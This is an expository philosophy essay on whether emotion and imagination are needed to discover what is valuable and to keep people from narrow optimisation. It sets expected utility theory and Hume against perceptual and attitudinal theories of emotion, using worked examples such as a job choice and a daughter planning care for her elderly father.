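# Are emotion and imagination needed to identify values and avoid narrow optimisation?

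## What is being claimed, and what is the calculative alternative?

Philosophers disagree about how people find out what is worth pursuing, and about what keeps them from sacrificing everything else to a single goal. One long-standing view is that emotion and imagination help with both. Its main rival is the calculative model, which treats deciding well as computing which option best satisfies the preferences or objectives an agent already has. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for most of the past people were interested in emotions mainly because they saw them as a threat and wanted to understand it. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa, in 1987, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in 1994, independently stressed the importance of emotions in decision-making. Research on emotion has since revived, based on the conviction that practical reason needs emotion.

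### Two jobs and their weights

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one from a bank and one from a school, and scores each from 0 to 10 on three things she cares about.

| | Pay | Interest | Time with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| School | 5 | 7 | 8 |

If she gives pay a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the bank wins by 7.2 to 6.0. If she gives pay 0.2, interest 0.3 and family 0.5, the school wins by 7.1 to 5.1. With interest held at 0.2, the bank wins when the weight on pay is above roughly 0.47. These sums don't require feelings, since a spreadsheet can do them.

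The hard part is choosing the weights. She could borrow them from a friend, but then the table would reflect the friend's priorities. She could infer them from her own past choices, but those show what she has cared about so far, and she may regret some of them. She also has to judge which factors to include and how to score them. She left out whether the work helps anyone, and her 8 for family time depends on whether she is counting hours in the house or hours when she is awake and unhurried.

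### Emotion, affect, imagination, desire

Affect is the broadest of the terms and covers felt states that present things as good or bad: emotions, moods, pleasure and pain. An emotion is an affective state directed at something, such as fear of a dog or guilt about a theft. A gloomy mood about nothing in particular is affect but not emotion. There is no generally agreed definition of emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, this is partly because theorists want a definition that both fits ordinary speech and is useful for theory, and these aims can conflict. According to an older version of the entry, philosophers from Plato to Hume roughly agreed that an emotion is a response to an event that concerns the person, and that it sets off bodily changes and typically motivates some characteristic behaviour.

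To imagine a situation, an experience or a viewpoint is to represent it without having to believe it is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) notes that the person doesn't have to wish for it or expect it either. The woman with the two offers can picture getting home from the bank at nine on a wet Tuesday whether or not she thinks this will happen.

A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake and not only as a means. David Hume gave the standard illustration in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume argued that the chain of reasons cannot go on for ever, so something must be desirable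 on its own account.

Desire is easily confused with emotion, and confusing them makes the dispute trivial. A calculative model already contains preferences, so if every preference counted as an emotion, choice would need emotion by definition, and a defender of calculation could readily agree. On the most widely held theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire sets out, a desire is fundamentally a disposition to act. Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some. Good feelings about tea often accompany that desire but aren't essential to it. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) likewise describes an account that characterises desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action.

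This separates the concepts, but it does not show that human desires often operate without feeling, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives pleasure and displeasure a role in nearly all decision making. He also distinguishes affective desires from bare goal states, which many philosophers conflate. If he is right, a model that lists only goals leaves out much of what moves people. But that alone would not show that a decision-maker with unfelt goals must choose worse.

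### What expected utility theory supplies

The standard calculative model is expected utility theory. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When she does not know which outcome an act will bring, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the rule as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the woman's second set of scores can serve as utilities, and the school has a one-in-five chance of closing within the year, which she scores at 2. The school job is then worth 0.8 × 7.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.08, still above the bank's 5.1. It stays ahead until the chance of closure reaches about 39 per cent.

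Utilities in this sense must show how much better one outcome is than another, and economists and philosophers work this out using gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, so Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. She is then offered a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she finds the two equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

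John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 when this procedure works in general. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
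- Independence: her ranking of two options stays the same when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

An agent meets these conditions if and only if her preferences match those of someone maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

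Most choices in life, unlike lotteries, come without stated probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage therefore started from acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella brings a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. He proved that if an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, we can derive from them a utility function and a single set of probabilities, and can represent her as maximising expected utility using those probabilities and utilities.

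Both results are representation theorems, which show how to represent consistent preferences as numbers but not which preferences to have. A person can use her settled preferences over simple cases to calculate what she should choose in complicated ones. But she cannot learn what she ultimately cares about from her utility function, because the function only summarises preferences she must already have. Decision theorists acknowledge this limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) are more sceptical, and argue in *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory* that the theorems cannot even justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

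This matters most for the completeness condition. Someone torn between a career as a dancer and a career as a doctor in a remote region may have no preference yet, and many theorists deny that rationality obliges her to have one. Most of them require only that she could form a preference without breaking the other rules. That requirement excludes preferences that would break those rules, but gives her very little guidance on how to form a good one.

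Narrow optimisation is pursuing one goal or measure so hard that other things of value are destroyed or ignored, often because the pursuer has settled on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A person can maximise a utility function without being single-minded, though critics sometimes assume otherwise. A teacher's utility function could put all the weight on pay, or spread it over pay, interest, family and her duties to her pupils. It can also count kindness and honesty, since the description of an outcome may include the fact that she lied to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the contrary impression to economic models that happen to use selfish preferences.

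This breadth means the theory rules out very little. If the description of an outcome can include anything an agent cares about, an analyst can make nearly any pattern of choice come out consistent. A calculative model can therefore accommodate a mad set of values as well as a rich one.

### Hume's division of labour

Hume made a similar split two centuries before the theorems, in *Of liberty and necessity* and the sections that follow it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers facts and traces causes, while passion sets ends. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum would not move him otherwise. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason alone never produces an action, and that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

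Hume added that a passion does not represent anything as being so, and therefore cannot be false. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. This is why he notoriously wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, though he was not recommending that preference. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), rejects the reading of Hume as an irrationalist. Hume's later *Enquiry* supports Millican, as it gives reason a considerable share in moral judgement because working out whether a practice helps or harms society can take a great deal of reasoning.

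Hume's regress supports a need for emotion less than the word "passion" suggests. He counted among the passions certain calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, which cause little emotion and which people know more by their effects than by any sensation. The regress shows that an agent must want something for its own sake. A defender of calculation can accept that, since it leaves open whether the wanting has to be felt. Hume also argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and this claim has no counterpart in the formula. If he is right, a person driven by one aim needs some other aim or feeling to stop her, and seeing the facts more clearly will not be enough.

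The older view ranks reason above passion, and Hume thought most moral philosophy, ancient and modern, rested on it. The Stoics held that passions such as fear and grief are mistaken judgements, which treat wealth, health or reputation as real goods when virtue is the only one. Immanuel Kant held that reason can by itself give us principles to act on, and that duty binds people whatever they feel. Carla Bagnoli's *Introduction* to a collection on morality and the emotions describes the worry behind such views, which is that if emotions take possession of us, we are not in control and so not autonomous. Neither the Stoics nor Kant thought of reason as maximising a utility function. One can therefore deny that calculation can identify what is valuable and still hold that reason can, so an argument for emotion has to answer this view as well as the calculative one.

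### The two claims, and what "needed" means

The identification claim is that emotion or imagination is needed to find out what is valuable. On this view, the woman learns how much her evenings at home are worth partly through her dismay when she pictures losing them. The restraint claim is that emotion or imagination is needed to prevent narrow optimisation. On this view, once she is at the bank and earning bonuses, she needs guilt or a vivid sense of her children's disappointment to stop her giving the job everything.

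Either claim could be true without the other. A man may know exactly what his family is worth and still work every weekend. His neighbour may keep Sundays free because his religion requires it, without ever having asked what the day is for. Emotion and imagination can also have separate roles. Picturing a Tuesday evening might only supply information about what the job would be like, which a calculative model could use.

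Both claims are also ambiguous, because "needed" can mean several things.

Emotion is needed in a causal sense if humans choose badly without it. Evidence about people with damaged emotional processing bears directly on this claim. The claim is only about humans, and it does not imply that emotion is part of choosing well, just as needing sleep to think clearly does not make sleep part of thinking.

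The developmental sense concerns how people become good judges. In the Aristotelian tradition, as Bagnoli describes it, moral education means shaping the emotions and directing them toward ends worth choosing. An adult who learned through pity what is wrong with cruelty might now recognise a cruel act while feeling hardly anything. She would have needed feeling to learn what is wrong with cruelty, but not to recognise it on that occasion.

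A much stronger claim is that emotion is part of grasping a value. To grasp a value is to appreciate what is good or bad about something, not just to know that it is good or bad. Someone who had never been attached to anybody could know that bereavement is bad, and even predict how the bereaved will behave, but on this view would still not grasp what is bad about it. Bagnoli quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who writes that "the affective disclosure of value is the beginning of our ethical life". If emotion is needed in this constitutive sense, nothing could substitute for it, because an unfeeling judge could not grasp the value. Experiments on choice cannot settle the matter alone, because an unfeeling judge might still choose well.

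Finally, emotion may be needed only for a role that something else could also fill, as a dialysis machine can do a kidney's work. Amélie Rorty, on Bagnoli's account, held that emotions direct attention to the aspects of a situation that matter, and some such sorting has to happen before anyone can deliberate. If good choice requires only that something pick out the relevant features, or interrupt when one aim is crowding out the rest, then humans may use emotion to do this while another agent uses a process that involves no feeling.

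## Can someone know what is valuable without feeling it?

Whether someone without emotions could know what is valuable depends partly on what emotions are. If fear is only a racing heart that follows the judgement that a dog is dangerous, someone who never feels it can still judge the dog correctly. Many philosophers think fear is more than that, and a popular alternative view compares emotion to sight.

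### Emotion as a kind of perception

According to the perceptual theory, emotions present things as good or bad in particular ways, somewhat as sight presents things as red or square. De Mesel, reviewing Christine Tappolet's book *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), summarises her version of the theory as the claim that emotions are perceptual experiences of properties such as being fearsome, disgusting or admirable.

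Deonna and Teroni's *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* explains that the debate concerns "value" in the narrow sense of properties of particular things, such as a joke being funny or a death being a loss. People often use the word for ideals such as friendship or solidarity instead. The paper describes someone on a hunt who sees an indistinct shape a few yards off and hears heavy breathing. The gamekeeper tells her that a wild boar is about to attack. Philosophers who tie emotion closely to value would say that her fear also makes her aware that the boar is dangerous.

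The theory is appealing partly because it avoids problems with an older theory, which holds that an emotion is simply a judgement about value. A person can judge that living in Tokyo is dangerous without being afraid of living there. Babies and animals seem to feel fear, though they probably can't make judgements that require a concept of danger. Perception has a felt quality, and one can perceive something without having a concept for it.

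Sabine Döring and others conclude from comparing emotion with perception that emotion can be a source of knowledge about value. Deonna and Teroni (2025) set out the argument with two cases in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* Someone who sees a red apple on the table is entitled to judge that it is there, unless she has a reason for doubt, such as having just taken hallucinogenic mushrooms. Likewise, when Sam sees a dog with big teeth behaving erratically and feels afraid, his fear entitles him to judge that the dog is a threat. If the fear really makes him aware of a threat, he knows that there is one. Emotion would not be the only source of such knowledge, since Sam could also have heard about the dog from a neighbour.

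### Johnston's argument from specific values

Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, argues for a stronger claim. He discusses affect rather than emotions, because he thinks emotions typically arise only after something has attracted or repelled a person. He focuses on values so specific that most have no name. Beauty and charm are general, but a particular song is beautiful in its own way, and a friend may be charming in a way that nobody else quite shares.

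Johnston compares these values with colours. A person has to have sensed cherry red to make more than a few judgements about it. Similarly, he argues, she has to have been open to the specific ways in which things are charming, banal or horrific before she can make judgements about them. She can use these judgements in her reasoning, but reason cannot produce them, so a being without the right sensibility would be ignorant of these values. Johnston does not require strong feeling every time, since a cool response is sometimes appropriate.

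He gives letters of recommendation as an everyday example. Praise that could apply to anyone leaves the reader wondering whether the writer really admired the candidate. Detailed praise suggests that the writer paid attention, even if it mentions what look like small flaws.

This argument has a partial answer. A woman who cannot hear music might still refer to the quality that moves her sister in a certain song, and might learn a good deal about it, such as which other songs have it, who else responds to it, and how much her sister would pay to hear it live. That is enough for some purposes, including buying a present, but she could not tell whether a new song had the quality unless someone told her. The argument is also most convincing for what Johnston calls sensuous values. It is harder to see why someone who has never been moved by the value of clean water for strangers, or of a fair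 trial, could not know it.

Johnston also claims that affect makes a person's own conduct intelligible to him. Suppose a man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge may well move him, but he will wonder why he is doing it. A chess addict who wishes he could stop doesn't wonder why he plays, because the appeal of chess is obvious to him. Believing that an activity is worthwhile is not enough to make doing it intelligible. Johnston imagines a lecturer, teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, who begins to hear his own words as if he were overhearing them in a bus station. The lecturer still believes the course is good for his students, but he has to force himself to finish.

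Something has gone wrong for the lecturer, but he still believes the course is valuable, and that belief helps him get through the hour. So the example supports the claim that we need affect to live well more strongly than the claim that we need it to know what is worth doing.

All of this assumes that affect detects values that exist independently of it. Hume disagreed, and said taste gilds and stains objects with colours borrowed from sentiment. A follower of Hume can say that disgust at rotting carcasses kept our ancestors away from infection, even though there was nothing disgusting in the world for it to detect. Johnston replies that evolution fits his own view equally well, because creatures that could detect what is disgusting would also have avoided carcasses. He grants that this does not refute the rival view, and relies more on cases like the doorknobs. Revulsion at hurting someone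 makes sense to the person who feels it in a way that the urge does not, and he thinks we can explain this only if the revulsion presents something as bad. If Hume's followers are right, a person who never felt disgust would lack a reaction but would not overlook anything in the carcass.

### Emotion as readiness to act

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni once defended a perceptual theory of emotion and then gave it up. They point out that emotion has no organ of its own, as sight has the eyes, and that emotions, unlike perceptions, are positive or negative. People can also have emotions about things they cannot perceive, such as a stock-market crash they think is likely. Their more serious objection is that an emotion always depends on some other mental state. A person can see the redness of a tomato without already being aware of it, but to fear a dog she must first see it, hear it or believe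 that it is there.

Deonna and Teroni's alternative, the attitudinal theory, distinguishes an attitude from its content. Mary looks out of the window and believes that the weather is nice. Jean, who has not opened the blinds, wants it to be nice. They have different attitudes to the same content. Similarly, when a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they take different attitudes to the same remark. On the perceptual theory, they would have to be perceiving two different things, its funniness and its offensiveness. According to the attitudinal theory, each emotional attitude is a felt bodily readiness to act. An angry person feels ready to retaliate, and an ashamed person feels a tendency to disappear from sight.

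An emotional attitude is correct only if its object has the relevant value. In Deonna and Teroni's example, fear of a dog is correct if and only if the dog is threatening. Philosophers also call such an emotion "fitting", meaning that its object merits it.

The perceptual theory still has defenders. Mauro Rossi and Tappolet argue in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?* that Deonna and Teroni's main argument fails to show that values are absent from the content of emotions, and that the attitudinal theory itself faces a dilemma. *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* (Milona 2021) examines the charge that the perceptual theory conflicts with how people ordinarily talk and think about their emotions. On either theory, an emotion can be right or wrong about its object, and neither theory alone shows that someone who lacks the emotion cannot reach the same verdict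 another way.

### Valjean's theft and Mary's tomato

*How Emotions Grasp Value* (Kauppinen, 2024) begins with a scene from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, an embittered ex-convict, has stolen silver from a bishop, and the bishop has saved him from the police by saying it was a gift. Still confused about what kind of man he is, Valjean takes an orphan boy's only coin. He knows that this is wrong and that he has no excuse. He feels the wrong only when it is too late to undo the harm, and he lies awake weeping with guilt and shame. In Kauppinen's view, he has come to appreciate the wrongness he already knew about.

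The model for this change is a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a colour scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white world, knows from her reading that a tomato in the kitchen is red. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is for something to be red. Kauppinen describes this as a move from knowing to grasping. This follows Michael Strevens, who holds that a true belief must be secure enough to count as knowledge and clear enough to count as grasp. The distinction also applies to facts unrelated to colour or value. In an example from David Bourget, a person knows that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but grasps it only when she sees or pictures a small apple seed next to a basketball.

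Kauppinen draws on the Stoics to explain why feeling should do for values what sight does for colours. On the reading he adopts, a person first receives an impression and then assents to it or refuses. Epictetus observed that even a sage will turn pale when a building collapses, but will refuse to accept that there is anything to fear. Kauppinen thinks an emotional experience is such an impression, and that its content is more like an instruction than a report. In fear of an escaped gorilla, the instruction is to get away in order to protect oneself. In guilt, it is to make amends in order to repair a relationship, and in grief, it is to dwell on what one has lost in order to keep it at the centre of one's life.

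Kauppinen adds that the experience directs a person to treat something about the gorilla, such as its strength, as a presumptively decisive reason to get away, meaning a reason to act on unless weighty considerations count against it. Someone who takes her fear at face value will want to flee and will believe that the gorilla is dangerous. But feelings don't always motivate. A person reading about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti can be angry at the enslavers without wanting to do anything, because there is nothing left to do.

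With this theory in place, the argument about grasp goes as follows:

1. To grasp a value fully, a person needs an experience that makes manifest what it is to have that value.
2. Values by their nature are positive or negative and give reasons to respond.
3. So the experience must itself feel good or bad and direct the person to respond.
4. Only emotions and similar feelings, such as felt attraction and aversion, are like this.
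5. So nobody fully grasps a value without such a feeling.

The feeling must also be fitting, and the person must at least accept that the reason it presents is real. Suppose Valjean, wishing to be a better man, had looked for the boy to return the coin and gone on to reform his life, but had felt no more than he would when doing a routine chore. On Kauppinen's account, he would have known that the theft was wrong without fully grasping its wrongness.

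Kauppinen finds further support in the limits of feeling. In a 2005 study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people were willing to give more to treat one named child than to provide the same treatment to a group of eight. He suggests that we struggle to grasp how much worse many deaths are than one because our feelings do not keep up with the numbers. That may be so, but the same people could easily work out by arithmetic that eight deaths are worse than one, even though relying on feeling would lead them to the wrong ranking.

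The argument depends heavily on the assumption in its first step, which Kauppinen adopts only provisionally. Someone might say instead that grasping a fact is the ability to draw the right inferences from it and to say what would be different if the facts changed. The basketball would then help only because it improves that ability. Kauppinen stays neutral about cases like the basketball and relies on colour, where experience does seem indispensable. It is less clear that grasping danger requires feeling fear. He admits in a note that it is tempting to think a person who is good at managing a threat can grasp that it is dangerous without feeling afraid, and he suggests that fear is really about threats one cannot manage. A bomb-disposal officer would then grasp the danger calmly, and fear would play a part only if the bomb got beyond her control. This protects the theory, but it comes close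 to admitting that people can grasp danger itself without fear.

### Anger needs reasons of its own

In 2013 Michael Brady raised a difficulty for the perceptual theory. If someone asks a man how he knows that the wheelbarrow is in the shed, "I saw it" is normally a sufficient answer. If someone asks him why he thinks a remark was offensive, "It made me angry" is not. People will want to know exactly what the speaker said, in what context and with what intention. Good answers to those questions support his judgement directly, and his anger seems to have added nothing. Deonna and Teroni compare emotion, on this view, to a messenger who delivers the evidence without contributing any.

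One reply is that the facts alone are not enough for someone to judge that an act is offensive. Stepping on someone's foot, reading her private emails and keeping her waiting for an hour at the doctor's can all be offensive, though they have little in common physically. According to this reply, people can group them together only because they all provoke anger, and someone who never got angry would not know how to apply the idea of an offence to a new case. Deonna and Teroni set out this reply and then question it. If awareness of the facts can justify anger without any earlier impression of offence, it is hard to see why it can't also justify the judgement that the act is offensive.

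They also describe how we might tell that a person's anger responds to offence. Jane gets angry when a man steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if he had pushed her, but not if he had stepped on her foot by accident or apologised at once. Even an observer who never felt anger could learn that pattern, although he might take a long time and make more mistakes.

Brady himself gives emotion a different role, in which it prompts a search and the search produces the evidence. A woman woken at night by a noise feels afraid, so she gets up to check for danger. A man feels ashamed at breakfast and goes back over what he said at last night's party. Without such prompts, people would probably notice much less of what matters. But something other than a feeling could fill this role, because it would only need to start the search.

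Kauppinen once defended a view close to the perceptual theory, but now accepts that Brady and others have given serious reasons to doubt that emotions justify beliefs about value. He thinks emotions contribute to understanding instead, so the objection does not affect his claim about grasp. The *Inquiry* paper *Knowing value and acknowledging value* (2025) goes further, rejecting the dominant view that emotions are important because they make us aware of values. It proposes another account of how emotions evaluate. One possibility along these lines is that a person who has an emotion is using an awareness of value she already has. Valjean's guilt would then be his way of facing up to the wrong. That fits Hugo's story at least as well as the idea that guilt revealed something to him, since he knew from the start that he was doing wrong.

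### Fear of harmless things

Michael knows that a small bug is hardly dangerous, but he shivers at the sight of it anyway. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it conflicts with the person's own judgement. Such cases count against the theory that emotions are judgements, because on that theory Michael would have to judge both that the bug is dangerous and that it isn't. They fit the perceptual theory better. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and Michael's fear could be a similar illusion.

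But if emotions often go wrong, it is not obvious why anyone should trust them about value. Defenders of the perceptual theory answer that sight misleads people too, and that other evidence can cancel the support an emotion gives to a judgement. A bad-tempered man who attends a weekly anger-management class is not entitled to conclude from his anger that someone has insulted him. This answer is reasonable, but it makes emotion a less independent source of knowledge, because the man needs other information about what counts as an insult to correct his anger. Some of that information may come from calmer feelings, but some comes from what he knows about his temper and what the other person meant.

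Bennett Helm pointed out that a man who goes on fearing a bug he knows is harmless seems a little irrational, while nobody is irrational for seeing the stick as bent. Tappolet can answer that people can retrain their emotional dispositions, so it makes sense to criticise them for their fears. Even so, the man still has a conflict between what he feels and what he thinks, while someone who recognises a visual illusion has no conflict left to resolve.

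Kauppinen has less trouble here because he separates having an impression from assenting to it. Michael's feeling directs him to get away, but he refuses to accept that he has reason to. Sometimes a feeling moves a person without her assent, as when someone is afraid to step onto an aeroplane that she believes is safe. Neither person grasps a danger, because there is none. Kauppinen's own example is an overfriendly poodle, which may scare people but gives them no presumptively decisive reason to escape.

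The reply does show that feeling is not enough for grasp. Fear of the poodle and fear of the gorilla may feel much the same, but only the gorilla gives a person reason to run. To find that out, she has to consider what the animal can do and is likely to do. Ordinary evidence can settle those questions whether or not she is frightened.

### Learning about values from other people

People also learn what is valuable from parents, friends, books and argument. *Emotions and the phenomenal grasping of epistemic blameworthiness* (Magalotti, 2024) defends a view close to Kauppinen's but grants that people can learn in these ways without emotion. It discusses SM, a patient left unable to feel fear in nearly all circumstances by damage to her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Researchers exposed her to dangerous animals at an exotic pet shop, took her to a haunted house and showed her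 horror films. She reported excitement and curiosity but no fear, though she remarked that most people would probably find the films frightening. She was also unafraid when people held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

Magalotti presumes that SM knew she was in danger, because SM knew that a gun could kill her. SM could learn which things are dangerous from other people or from a theory, and might even use the word "dangerous" expertly, but Magalotti thinks SM would still lack a grasp of danger. The researchers did not ask SM about this, so her case illustrates the difference between knowledge and grasp but is not evidence that grasp requires fear.

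Magalotti also imagines aliens who are much like us but never feel anger, indignation or guilt. They stop trusting friends who break promises, punish wrongdoers as a deterrent, and keep their children away from people who harm others. She allows that they might be entirely reliable about who is to blame, but denies that they would grasp that person's blameworthiness. She compares them to someone looking at a map on which darker shades of red mark higher rates of child hunger. He can see that the rate is higher in Madagascar than in France, but Magalotti doubts that he grasps this as worse if he feels nothing.

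Deonna and Teroni are less willing to separate competence from feeling. They describe neo-sentimentalism, a group of views on which understanding that a remark is offensive means understanding that anger would be an appropriate response. On these views, someone without emotions would have great difficulty developing a rich set of value concepts. Magalotti's aliens do not refute this claim about how people acquire and understand such concepts, because she stipulates that the aliens are reliable.

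A defender of emotion can also argue that testimony about value may depend on other people's feelings. Before she sees the tomato, Mary may use the word "red" partly by deferring to people who have seen red things. SM could defer in the same way to people who feel fear. If all testimony about value goes back to someone who felt something, emotion would be needed somewhere in a community, though not in every member.

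Feeling does not seem necessary for identifying danger, since a record of injuries would show which things are dangerous. But the record would be useful only to someone who already thought injury was bad, and it could not show her that injury is bad. This returns us to Hume's question about final ends, for which no further reasons can be given.

Kauppinen suspects that feeling plays a part even in moral theory. He suggests that philosophers believe their principles because they feel the appeal of what those principles imply in particular cases, and then generalise. Alison Hills has objected that we can grasp things that nobody could perceive, such as moral principles. This raises a similar worry about emotion, since it is hard to say which emotion would correspond to the principle that there is a strong reason to keep promises freely made. Kauppinen answers that people grasp a principle through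 its instances, and he is content to say that those who can't do this don't grasp it. He also cites Kant in support, because Kant thought that we become conscious of duty through a feeling of respect for the moral law. But Kant thought this feeling only makes us aware that the law binds us, and is not the source of the law.

These arguments therefore do not show that a person must feel something to know that it is valuable. Johnston's argument comes closest, for the specific charm of a song or a friend. The others make it plausible that someone who knows a value without feeling it does not fully grasp it. But the identification claim is mainly about finding out what is valuable, so its defenders need a further argument, either that people first come to know final ends through feeling or that fully grasping a value leads them to new knowledge.

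Neither Kauppinen nor Magalotti has fully explained what grasping a value adds to knowing about it. Magalotti finds it intuitive that a person who both knows and grasps something is better placed than one who only knows it, but leaves a full defence for another paper. Kauppinen says that grasp makes it harder to explain away a wrong one already knows about. He also says it is part of virtue, since a man whose reason favours giving to war orphans but whose feelings oppose it is not fully virtuous. Finally, he expects grasp to help with judgements about unfamiliar situations, which would make it directly relevant to finding out what is valuable. The woman with the two job offers might learn from a friend she trusts that evenings with her children are worth more than she had supposed. If the bank then offered her two free afternoons in exchange for her Saturdays, she would have to ask him again,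 unless he had also explained what mattered about the evenings.

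## How does emotion help to settle what a vague value requires?

A person can be sure that something is valuable and still not know what it requires of her. Suppose Ruth's father is eighty-four and lives alone, two hours' drive from her. In March he fell in his kitchen and lay there until a neighbour came. Ruth is sure she should take good care of him. She could move him to a care home near her, pay carers to visit him twice a day, or give him her spare room. His doctor puts the chance of another serious fall this year at 10 per cent in the care home and 25 per cent in his own house.

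The care home is clearly better than his own house if good care means preventing injuries, but he should stay where he is if it means letting him go on living as he likes. The doctor's figures are the same either way, and a calculative model cannot rank the options until Ruth says what would count as a good outcome. She first has to work out what the general end of good care amounts to in this case, which philosophers call specifying the end.

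Moving to an even more general goal doesn't help. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, imagines wanting a blender, deciding on a food processor instead, and then dropping both for expensive spices. Someone who thinks all practical reasoning is about means might say the real goal was a kitchen gadget, but the spices rule that out, so he has to propose a more general goal, such as excitement in the kitchen. If he keeps generalising, he will arrive at happiness. Millgram calls happiness a "dummy goal" because nobody can look for the means to it before working out what it would consist in.

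### Means, parts and specifications

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that the Greek phrase translated as "means", literally "toward the end", covers both means to an end and parts of the end. A cloak is a means of keeping warm, while Ruth's Sunday lunch with her father is part of taking care of him. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom.

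Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks this gets Aristotle wrong. On her reading, he really did deny that we deliberate about ends, because he restricted deliberation to matters within our power and thought that nature sets our ends. She adds that he left room for other kinds of reasoning about ends, quite possibly including specification. So Ruth can reason about what good care is, whether or not Aristotle would have called it deliberation.

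Aurel Kolnai took a more extreme position. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits him with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Yet he described specification, in a passage Millgram quotes, as "shot through with arbitrariness" and even deceitful. His worry is understandable. Ruth is tired and short of money, and she could decide that good care is whatever the cheapest home provides and tell herself that she had discovered this.

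Millgram sets out Sarah Broadie's logical argument for a similar doubt. A specific end has more content than a general one, so it can't be deduced from the general one alone. Adding facts about falls and fees won't make the deduction work. Neither will adding truths of logic or formal remarks, such as that good care lacks nothing. A premise stating what good care consists in would make it work, but then Ruth would need to know where that premise came from.

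Henry Richardson agrees that deduction will not settle what a vague value requires. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to finding means to an end. Under the definition he gave in a 1990 article, roughly, anything that satisfies the specific end must also satisfy the general one, and the added detail about who, when, where or how must be relevant to the general end. Both "care for Dad in a way that leaves him in charge of his day" and "care for Dad in a way that keeps him from getting hurt" meet these conditions.

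The definition therefore leaves Ruth with a choice. Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes that she choose the specification that fits best with all her other ends. He offers no formula for this choice. He later developed the theory in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. Garver's review of that book quotes his remark that practical reasoning has no useful logic of its own.

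### Noticing what bears on the decision

To judge how well a specification fits, Ruth has to know which facts and which of her ends are relevant. The facts she could consider are unlimited, and include the loose carpet on her father's stairs, the bus timetable, her brother's divorce and the colour of the care home's curtains. She cannot check whether each one matters, because she would never finish.

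Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions deal with this problem. On his account, an emotion draws attention to some features of a situation, and to certain questions and inferences, and leaves the rest in the background. People learn what an emotion responds to from what he calls paradigm scenarios. These are typical situations, first met in childhood and later in stories, that pair a kind of object with a normal response to it. According to Bagnoli, de Sousa thinks biology and culture both help to set the standards for when an emotion is appropriate.

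Suppose Ruth takes her father to look round the care home. The manager is friendly, but asks Ruth, rather than her father, whether he takes sugar. Ruth is embarrassed for him, and for the rest of the visit she notices how often people talk about him rather than to him. On the drive back she realises that she does it too. She now thinks of being spoken to directly as part of good care, which she hadn't before.

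A printed assessment form can also cut the search short. A district nurse who uses one ignores the curtains too, and she would probably remember to ask about his tablets, which Ruth forgot. But the form lists only what its designers thought of. Ruth's embarrassment made her notice that people talk over him, which nobody had told her to look for. That is a good reason to pay attention to such feelings, although the embarrassment doesn't show how much being talked over matters.

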